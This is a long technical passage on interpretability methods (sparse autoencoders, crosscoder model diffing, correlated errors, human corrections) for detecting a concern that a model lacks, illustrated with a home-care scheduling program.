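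A longer list isn't always better, though. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each color and shape, and two are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each colored shape, so only one is active and the sparsity penalty is lower, but it has no entry for blue. They found a similar effect in a real dictionary, from GPT-2. When they trained a second autoencoder on its directions, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A tester could therefore find an entry for "widow spending Christmas alone" but none for company.

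A concept can also be on the list but fail to activate in some cases where it applies. In *feature absorption*, a general latent stops activating wherever a more specific one takes over, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines how this happens. Shi and colleagues give a two-feature version that fits the home-care model well. Suppose the model has a feature for patients without company and another for patients whose only visitor has died, which is active only when the first one is. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Of 100 patients without company, 30 have lost their only visitor.

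| Dictionary | Penalty for the 70 | Penalty for the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 70 × 1 | 30 × 2 | 130 |
| The specific latent also carries "without company" | 70 × 1 | 30 × 1.41 | 112 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favors the second because its specific latent, despite having a longer direction (√2, or about 1.41), adds less to the training penalty than two active latents would. The latent for "without company" no longer activates for the 30 bereaved patients. Every example that activates it fits its label, so someone who checks the label against those examples will find nothing wrong.

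In a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with S was not active on the word "short", but a latent for "short" was. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The average rate of this failure, called absorption, reached about 35% and was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, although it was measured only on this spelling task. A wider dictionary therefore includes rarer concepts, but its latents for common concepts miss more cases.

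### The part that no latent explains

The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which researchers also call dark matter. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it accounted for up to 35% of the variance in the activations.

Unlike random noise, the residual has a good deal of structure, so it could hide a concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear formula applied to the activations predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the dictionary. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same passages.

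For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fitted formula puts the share of variance that a dictionary of n latents leaves unexplained at 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317). That is 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for about a million and 19% for a billion, and it never falls below 18.6%. This lower limit is extrapolated from existing dictionaries, and another method might get below it. Engels and colleagues suspect that the part of the residual that the linear formula can't predict contains few undiscovered features. Autoencoders they trained on that part did worse and produced latents that were harder to interpret.

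A component that accounts for little of the variance in a model's activations can still have a large effect on its output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a proprietary model in which researchers split the activations for a concept into a small component, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the small component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance could therefore miss something that strongly affects the schedule.

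### What later tests found

The strongest evidence on whether such a list is complete now comes from systems whose concepts researchers know in advance. A model trained on chess moves, for example, has to represent the board, whose true state is known. According to Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries for such a model scored 0.48 for how well single latents matched properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. Dictionaries for a network with random weights scored 0.11, so those for the trained model had found real concepts, but fewer than the probes detected.

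In a harsher test on artificial data, which Shi and colleagues review, researchers generated activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, those designs recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. Other designs recovered more, up to 43% in that setting. The percentages don't carry over to language models, because real features overlap and depend on one another in ways that these didn't, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence of a complete list.

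Labels are also less reliable than they look. In an older study of the language model BERT, annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found a common pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. A latent labeled "loneliness" may respond to something else, so the tester should check it on new notes before counting the concept as present.

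The tester also can't easily tell which dictionary is best. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers compare dictionaries by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of these scores and recommends against using two. At some settings, both scores got worse as training went on, which would mean, if the scores were accurate, that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. On one of the two, a dictionary built from an artificial model's true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

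Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised methods such as probes are strong competitors to dictionaries when a tester already has a concept in mind. In one comparison on 500 concepts, the supervised methods detected the concepts better than dictionary latents did. A dictionary's particular advantage is that it can supply concepts nobody named, but the comparisons Shi and colleagues review don't measure how well it does that.

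A newer method might eventually show how long the list should be. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. On a language model with 67 million parameters, it used about 6,500 to 7,000 parts whether researchers allowed it half or four times the usual number. In the dictionary-like methods it was compared with, the number of latents in use grew with the number allowed. But the model was tiny, and removing certain combinations of parts that the method had marked as unimportant still changed the output drastically.

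### How much a failed search proves

Suppose the tester goes through a dictionary for the agency's model and finds no latent for some concept. How likely is it that the model lacks the concept? The answer needs three assumptions:

- Before the search, the chance that the model lacks the concept is 5%.
- The dictionary has latents for 60% of the concepts the model does have, and this concept is as likely to be among them as any other.
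- If the model lacks the concept, the tester never finds a latent for it by mistake.

Of 1,000 such concepts, the model would lack 50 and have 950. The dictionary would cover 570 of those 950 and miss 380. The search would fail for 430 concepts, the 50 the model lacks and the 380 the dictionary misses. A failed search raises the chance that the model lacks a concept from 5% to about 12% (50 in 430), so the model probably still has it.

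To raise it to 95%, the dictionary would have to cover about 99.7% of the model's concepts. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* observes that Templeton and colleagues instead measured what they call specificity, the chance that a concept is present in the text when its latent is active. A dictionary can have perfect specificity and still miss most of the model's concepts.

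The 60% comes from London boroughs, and a value may be easier or harder to find than a place name. Since coverage depends so much on frequency, the assumption that every concept is equally likely to have a latent is the weakest of the three. The priors and coverage in this table are only illustrative:

| Concept | Chance the model lacks it, before | Share of such concepts covered | Chance after a failed search |
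|---|---|---|---|
| Common in text | 0.1% | 99% | 9% |
| Fairly uncommon | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| Very rare | 30% | 5% | 31% |

Searching a dictionary of a model's concepts works worst for the concepts the model is most likely to lack. If the search fails to find a very rare concept, the chance that the model lacks it hardly changes, because the dictionary would have missed the concept even if the model had it. Failing to find a common concept raises that chance ninetyfold, but a large language model is so unlikely to lack a common concept that the search probably went wrong.

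A second dictionary helps only if it misses different concepts. If two dictionaries each covered 60% of the model's concepts independently, finding a concept in neither would raise the chance that the model lacks it to 25%. But when Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Estimating the total from this overlap, as biologists do when counting fish, would put only about a dozen features outside both dictionaries. Yet larger dictionaries of the same activations kept finding new features, because both small ones had caught the common concepts and missed the rare ones.

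### Dictionaries for one subject

Researchers can train a dictionary on text in which the rare concepts are common, instead of making it bigger. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small sample of text on a subject, search a large general corpus for similar passages, and continue training an existing dictionary on what they find. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The resulting dictionary had latents for many more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

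They also tried a loss that gives more weight to the passages the dictionary reconstructs worst. It replaces the average loss with (1/t) ln(average of e^(t × loss)). For four passages with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The new loss is 3.7 at t = 1 and approaches 5 as t grows, so the one difficult passage has much more influence on training. However, the resulting latents give less precise control over a concept.

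Somebody has to choose the subject first, but naming a subject is easier than naming a concern. The agency could start from a few hundred of its own nurses' notes, without deciding what matters in them, and get a dictionary with more detail on home care. Some of its labels might describe concerns that nobody at the agency would have listed. The method raises coverage only for the chosen subject. Muhamed and colleagues don't measure what share of the model's concepts it reaches, so the tester still has no figure to replace the 60%.

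### Using the list to check the tests

A list of the model's concepts can also show what a set of tests has left out. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) run every item of a benchmark through the model and record the average activity of each concept's latent over the item's tokens. A concept's coverage score is its total activity across the benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts, so a score of 1 means average coverage.

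Suppose the agency's dictionary had only four concepts, and their totals over the test notes were 6 for wounds, 5 for medication, 1 for family and 0 for pets. The average is 3, and dividing each total by it gives coverage scores of 2, 1.67, 0.33 and 0. The tests have covered wounds well, family poorly and pets not at all. When there are several benchmarks, a concept's overall score is the mean of its scores on each.

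Bohacek and colleagues found that ten well-known benchmarks entirely missed 314 of Llama 3.1 8B's concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. The missing concepts include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". The least covered concepts were often about how the model should describe itself or keep professional boundaries, while football was among the best covered. The scores changed little when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the items and reran the analysis.

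The agency's bound from 300 pairs of notes applies only to the kinds of situation in those notes. To find situations they leave out, the tester could compute coverage for the test notes and for a year of ordinary notes, and look for concepts that are active only in the ordinary ones. If "pets" is one of them, the tester should write pairs about patients with pets.

A second score is the model's average result on the items, weighted by how active the concept is in each. Suppose "family" has activities of 2, 1 and 0 on three items, and the model gets the first one wrong and the others right. The model's score for "family" is (2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / 3, or 0.33. A low score can point to a weakness, but Bohacek and colleagues warn that the concept may just come up in the hardest items. They also stress that a concept being active doesn't show that the model is competent with it.

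### Concepts that were never there

The method's main limit is that it can find gaps only for concepts in the dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that concepts absent from the model are "by construction invisible". If the agency's model had no concept of company, it would have no latent for company that could be active in the ordinary notes and inactive in the tests, so the comparison would not reveal the gap.

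The same is true of reading the list directly, even if the list were complete. As with the terms of the scoring formula, a reader could spot an alarming entry without knowing what to look for, but a missing concept has no entry. If the concept of company were missing from a list of 34 million labels, a reader would notice only by already having it in mind or by comparing the list with another one. Elhage and colleagues' hope of catching unknown unknowns is therefore much more realistic for wrong values than for missing ones.

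The model's list of concepts could be compared with an inventory from people, which has gaps of its own, or with a dictionary from another model. The comparison list should not come from the model under test. Sonnet's descriptions of its own latents have the same weakness as Claude's labels for its own values.

A model can also have a concept on its list without caring about it. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. One of their experiments resembles the home-care case. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and examined which latents made it favor "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The two most important latents represented wanting to be alone and sadness, and removing either changed the prediction.

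So a dictionary for that model contains entries close to loneliness, and the model uses them when it completes a sentence about John's feelings. Intervening on them while the model draws up a schedule would help show whether it also weighs loneliness against the drawbacks of a long visit.

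## Can comparison with another model reveal a missing concern?

A list of a model's concepts can't include one the model lacks, but a list made from another model might. Suppose the home-care agency borrows a second language model, called the reference model, runs both models on the same nurses' notes, and looks for concepts that only the reference model has. If one of them is "nobody visits", the tester learns about the gap without having thought of the need for company beforehand.

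Researchers compare how the two models respond to the same inputs. Comparing the labels of two separate dictionaries would not work well, because each dictionary misses many of its model's concepts and splits others in its own way. An entry in only one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

### Predicting one model's concepts from the other's activations

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, built such a method, RSVC, for networks that classify photographs. For one class of image, such as barbells, it works like this:

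1. **Extract concepts.** Cut the photographs into patches, run them through the reference model and save the activations. Split these into ten concepts, each with a coefficient for every patch that measures how strongly the concept is present. The patches with the highest coefficients show a person what the concept is.
2. **Predict.** Run the same patches through the tested model, and fit a linear regression that predicts each concept's coefficients from the tested model's activations.
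3. **Score.** Correlate the predicted coefficients with the real ones. A score near 1 means that the tested model's activations contain the concept, and a score near 0 means that the regression could not find it there.
4. **Measure importance.** Estimate how much each concept contributes to the reference model's decisions.
5. **Replace.** Swap one concept's real coefficients for the predicted ones, rebuild the reference model's activations from them, and see whether its classification changes.

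Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether RSVC can detect a missing concept by training two networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square pasted in. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck, so it helped to identify that species. The second network saw the square on half of all pictures, so it was no help in identifying birds. The first network developed a concept for the pink square, and RSVC's score for predicting that concept from the second network was about zero. Two other concepts matched well. Both networks classified about 34% of the test pictures correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

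Between real networks, most concepts scored above 0.6. Concepts of middling similarity and importance accounted for most of the difference in behavior, but some networks relied heavily on a concept that the other network's activations barely predicted. ResNet-50, for example, had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, overestimated this concept in pictures of weight plates and underestimated it in pictures of people around gym equipment, so ViT-S apparently represents the equipment but not the lifting. In the replacement test, worse predictions changed the reference model's classifications more, provided the concept was important to that model.

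The regression is a linear probe trained on labels from the reference model instead of a person, so it has a probe's weaknesses, and a low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent. The replacement test doesn't remove this doubt, because it measures what the concept does in the reference model. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried RSVC only on vision models.

In a later paper, *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), the same three researchers found that dictionary methods often miss known differences between similar models. The two models' concepts overlap so much that the pictures chosen to illustrate them look the same. Their new method needs no dictionary. For each input, it ranks all the other inputs by how close their activations are, separately in each model. For each pair of inputs, it then computes

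tanh(γ × (rank in reference − rank in tested model) / smaller rank)

where tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 and γ controls how quickly it gets there. Suppose one pair of notes has rank 1 in the reference and 101 in the tested model, and another pair has ranks 500 and 601. The gap is about 100 both times, but dividing by the smaller rank gives −100 for the first pair and −0.2 for the second. The method therefore concentrates on inputs that one model treats as near neighbors and the other doesn't, and it groups these into clusters for a person to examine.

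To test their method, the researchers took a bird classifier that scores each photograph on 112 concepts defined by people, and deleted the score for "spotted wing". The method compared the full set of scores with the reduced set. It produced a group of birds with spotted wings and showed that the reduced set mixed them with unspotted birds. A dictionary method produced nearly identical groups for both sets, all unrelated to spots.

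If the method were applied to nurses' notes, such a cluster might contain notes on a diabetic, a retired sailor and a woman with a broken hip. The tester would still have to notice that none of these patients has visitors. The method also tends to split a concept that runs through very different inputs, such as roundness, into narrower groups, and companionship may be a concept of that sort.

### One dictionary for two models

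Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, took another route in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, a latent j has a single activity fⱼ that applies to both models, but it has a separate direction in each. Writing R for the reference and T for the tested model, the two reconstructions are

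x̂ᴿ = bᴿ + f₁d₁ᴿ + f₂d₂ᴿ + …

x̂ᵀ = bᵀ + f₁d₁ᵀ + f₂d₂ᵀ + …

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the reference's activations, training has no use for its direction in the tested model, and that direction should shrink to nothing. The relative norm measures this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼᴿ‖ − ‖dⱼᵀ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴿ‖, ‖dⱼᵀ‖))

If a latent's direction has length 2 in both models, its relative norm is 0.5. Lengths of 2 in the reference model and 0 in the tested model give 1, and the reverse gives 0. Lengths of 2 and 1, in the same order, give 0.75, which is between shared and exclusive. To find candidates for missing concepts, the tester reads the labels of latents with a relative norm close to 1.

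Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic trained further to produce it. The latents' relative norms in the two models formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The latents specific to the base model may mark concepts that further training removed. Some of these represented conversations between a person and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

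Most of the exclusive latents, though, had no obvious meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also from Anthropic) reports that such latents tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. The tester may therefore be able to interpret few of the candidates.

### False absences

A latent that appears only in the reference model suggests that the tested model lacks a concept, but many of these apparent gaps are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the version that Google trained further for chat. The crosscoder labeled 3,176 latents as chat-only, so with the chat model as the reference, the base model would seem to lack 3,176 concepts. The paper found two reasons to doubt this,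 both caused by the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which penalizes each latent in proportion to its activity times the combined length of its two directions.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the penalty shrinks both strengths, to 0.75 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is then 1, as it would be if the base model lacked the concept.

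*Latent decoupling* happens when the base model's share of a concept ends up in other latents. The penalty doesn't prevent this. If a concept has activity 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for a single shared latent and 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate latents, one for each model. The crosscoder may therefore have a separate "no visitors" latent for each model, or represent the concept in one model by combining "widowed" and "nobody has phoned". Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

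Their test for these errors, latent scaling, finds the multiple of a chat-only latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

To find out which error occurred, Minder and colleagues computed the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and for the residual. In the shrinkage example, the base model's residual contains 0.2 of the concept and the chat model's contains 0.25, so the ratio for the residual is 0.8. A concept that the base model really lacked would give 0. A decoupled concept would give a high ratio for the reconstructed part. They counted a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its ratio was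 below 0.2 for the residual and below 0.5 for the reconstruction, and most of the 3,176 latents did not meet these criteria.

The remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active latents per batch of text, so nothing pushes a faint direction to zero. Representing one concept with two latents also uses up two of the limited places, which discourages decoupling. The new crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. They included one that is active when a user states something false and several for different kinds of requests that the chat model refuses.

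Minder and colleagues then checked whether the relative norm picks out latents that affect behavior. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

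Even with BatchTopK, adding every latent closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the residual contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the latents did. The crosscoder's list of differences can therefore omit a concept that one model lacks.

The method can also make an old concept look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this can happen when further training rotates the concept's direction, and it recommends treating every exclusive feature as a hypothesis. If the home-care tester finds a latent for isolation only in the reference model, that is a reason to run probes and minimal pairs for isolation on the agency's model.

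### Models built differently

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended model diffing from a base model and its chat version, which share an architecture and most of their training, to models from different companies. An ordinary crosscoder is biased toward shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models lowers the training loss more than one that helps with only one. It therefore learns concepts found in only one model late in training, if at all.

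Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary before training. Some latents can reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest can reconstruct both. The design sets an exclusive latent's direction for the other model to zero, so training doesn't have to shrink it.

A test of the dedicated crosscoder used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two imaginary models. One model's activations went through a random transformation, to imitate the way two networks can represent the same concept in different directions. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as it probably is for real models. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, while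 others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, because a researcher can filter out a false report but can't recover a concept that was left off the list. The tradeoff also suits a search for omissions, as long as the tester has the resources to check the reports.

A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reserved 5% of the dictionary for latents exclusive to one model. It found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen latent made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. To check that the latents were exclusive, the study trained a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer each latent's direction to the other model, where it had almost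 no effect.

They had expected these political differences from earlier research, so finding them doesn't show that the method works without prior knowledge. A second comparison gives better evidence. The method found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not known to look for. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had no counterpart. Using GPT-OSS as the reference had therefore revealed a consideration that one model acts on and the other doesn't.

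Three features of the study limit what a tester can expect from it:

- Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior.
- The results depended on chance. In three training runs with different random starting points, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the latent for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. A concept that each run misses one time in three will escape three independent runs about one time in 27, so repeating the training helps.
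- The researchers narrowed the list by picking latents whose labels sounded worrying. That suits a search for wrong values. A missing concern would sit on the reference's side under a harmless label, such as "asks after the family", and this filter would discard it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that "model-exclusive" describes a representation, not an ability. Llama can state the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that matches Qwen's and changes its answers in the same way.

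Comparing very different models can also hide an absence. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They trained both from scratch on the same text. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their directions in the two networks were almost unrelated, and the researchers concluded that it overstates how much the networks share. That conclusion may be too strong, since separately trained networks can use different directions for the same concept, but the result does mean that a tester can't rely on the label "shared" without checking it.

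### The same concepts with different weights

A crosscoder compares what two models represent, but two models can represent the same thing and give it different weight. If both models represent company but only the reference model gives it weight in the schedule, "company" will be a shared latent with a relative norm near 0.5, and a tester who reads only the latents exclusive to one model will miss it.

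When one model is a further-trained version of the other, the two probably differ mostly in how they use the concepts they share. Minder and colleagues review a series of studies suggesting this. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two models' directions were closely aligned for almost all shared latents but unrelated or opposed for a few thousand. They suspected that in those cases Claude was using an old concept in a new way.

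*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) builds on this observation. It compares base models with versions trained to follow human preferences, and classifies the shared latents by whether training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected the base model's direction. A weakened latent for company would be a useful clue but not proof, since a concept that takes up little of the activations can still strongly affect the output. Minder and colleagues also found that the chat model's activations were larger overall, which makes every shared latent look stronger in the chat model. A tester has to allow for such overall differences before concluding that one concept has weakened.

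Interventions measure more directly how much weight a model gives a concern. The tester could remove each shared latent from both models while they draw up the same schedules, and list the latents whose removal changes only the reference's schedules. The tester could then look for missing weight without naming a concern in advance. With so many tests, the tester would have to repeat each positive result on new notes to weed out false alarms.

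Comparing outputs takes fewer resources and doesn't require access to activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2026 method in which a language model reads many pairs of responses to the same prompts, groups the differences and proposes what distinguishes the two models. On many measures, it did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it found more abstract differences in behavior. The agency could give both models a thousand notes and have a third model describe the patients for whom the schedules disagree. If most of them have no visitors, the tester can check whether one of the models lacks a concern for such patients. The third model might also overlook what these patients have in common.

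### Which model should be the reference?

The choice of reference determines which omissions can show up at all.

| Reference | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the same model | Concepts that later training removed or weakened | Concepts that the model never learned |
| A model trained on other data | Concepts that the tested model's data rarely contained | Concepts that were rare in both sets of data |
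| A larger model trained on the same data | Concepts that the tested model was too small to learn | Concepts that the data hardly contained |

An earlier version of the model is a good comparison if the agency suspects that training on cost removed the concern. It is also the easiest to compare. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains a crosscoder on a series of snapshots from one model's training, which lets researchers follow a feature as it emerges and changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to models that have had further training on a narrow task, as the agency's has.

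There is less evidence on comparisons with a larger model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The middle layers of the two larger models shared a group of features distinct from the group in the smallest model's middle layers. They take this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear as models grow, but they had not yet examined what those features represent.

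A tester can also use several reference models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the relative norm to any number of models by computing each model's share of the total length of a latent's directions. With three references and one tested model, each has a share of 0.25 if all four use a concept equally. If the references use it equally and the tested model lacks it, each reference has a share of one third and the tested model has zero. Agreement among the references also makes it less likely that the latent is an accident of one model.

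Closely related models are easy to compare because their concepts line up, but for the same reason they are likely to have the same gaps. A reference model with a very different training history could reveal more, but it is harder to compare. Chaudhari and colleagues found that settings recommended for comparing a base model with its further-trained version worked badly on two networks trained separately.

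### Omissions that both models share

Comparing two models can't reveal a concept that both lack. Suppose the agency's model lacks 20 concerns that matter to patients. If the reference model lacks only two of them, a perfect comparison reveals the other 18. If the reference model lacks 15 of them, because it learned from much the same text, a perfect comparison reveals only five. The tester can't tell from the list of differences how many concerns both models lack, and may take a short list to mean that the agency's model lacks few.

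Nobody has counted the concerns that models share or lack, so the best available evidence is indirect and comes from their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although the companies had announced no connection between them. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the best available reference model may have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

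Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors have an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The paper concludes that consulting all three models adds only a little to consulting one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models often share errors, but its results give some hope for comparing them. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

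A vote among the reference models can lose a concern that only one of them has, but a search for differences can keep it. A tester with 15 references should therefore look at every concept that the agency's model lacks and at least one reference has, and let people judge which ones matter. The analogy to multiple-choice questions is limited, because a model can pick the right option by luck, while finding a missing concern doesn't involve choosing from four options.

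Before relying on a model as a reference, a tester can check how often it makes the same mistakes as the model being tested. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a measure that divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If the agency's model is wrong on 20 questions, the reference on 15, and both on 12, then at least one is wrong on 23. If they give the same wrong answer on 10 of those 12, the score is 10/23, or about 0.43. Among references of similar quality, the one with the lowest score is the most promising, particularly if the questions come from home care.

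### People as the reference

If models share too many gaps, we can compare a model with people instead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They divided knowledge into what both people and the machine have, what only people have, and what only the machine has, and looked for the last kind.

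The researchers first searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that correspond to a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. To find which of these concepts were novel, they ran AlphaZero's own games and human games through the network and kept only those containing information that appeared in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so the difference was not due to a narrower sample of human play.

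Another filter kept only concepts that could help a second AI system that didn't already know them. Finally, four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, and afterwards they found AlphaZero's moves more often. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the attack is under way, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side. Four players are a small sample, but their improvement shows that a comparison can turn up a concept nobody had named and that people can check it by learning it.

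The home-care tester wants the reverse, a consideration that nurses use and the program doesn't. The tester could copy the method by running the nurses' schedules and the program's schedules through the program's network and looking for directions that only the nurses' schedules use. This could reveal a concept that the program represents but never acts on. But the tester would see the nurses' schedules only through the program's activations, just as Schut and colleagues saw the human games only through AlphaZero's. If the program has no representation of company, its activations won't distinguish a visit that a nurse extended to keep a patient company from any other long visit. To catch that, the tester has to compare the nurses' choices directly with the program's.

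## Can people's corrections expose a concern the machine lacks?

The nurses already make that comparison whenever they change a schedule. Suppose the program gives a patient short visits and a nurse restores the long ones. In the scoring example, long visits cost more and do no better on punctuality or medical need, so no positive weights on those three considerations would favor the long visits. Nothing in the program shows the missing concern, but the considerations it weighs can't explain the nurse's change. A researcher can measure how poorly they explain it without knowing that company is the reason.

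Robotics researchers have worked out a way to use people's corrections to detect a concern that a robot lacks. Many robots learn from people by finding which of several hypotheses about a person's goals best fits that person's behavior. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, also test whether any of the hypotheses fits.

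### How well do the known features explain a push?

Their robot is an arm that carries a cup across a kitchen table. It chooses the path with the lowest cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the table. A person who dislikes the path can push the arm, which bends the path. The robot then works out what the push says about the weights, using a model of how people push:

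P(push) ∝ exp(−β × (cost of the new path + λ × effort))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", effort is the squared strength of the push, and λ sets how heavily effort counts. In this model, people tend to choose pushes that improve the path without much work. The number β measures how closely they follow that rule. At β = 0 every push is equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always gives the best push.

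Earlier methods fixed β in advance, while Bobu and colleagues estimate it. If the robot's features include what the person cares about, some set of weights will make the pushes look sensible and give a high β. If β is near zero for every set of weights, a feature is probably missing.

For pushes during a task, the robot needs a fast estimate:

1. Record the push, u, and how much it changes each feature the robot knows.
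2. Find u*, the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. Compute β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of a push.

The formula gives β̂, the value of β that makes the observed push most likely. Apart from terms that don't contain β, the push's log probability is −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β, which is highest at β̂.

Suppose a robot's model includes only one feature, the cup's height above the table, and a push has two dimensions, down and sideways. Let λ be 1.

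| Push | Down | Sideways | Effort | Effort of the gentlest equivalent | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

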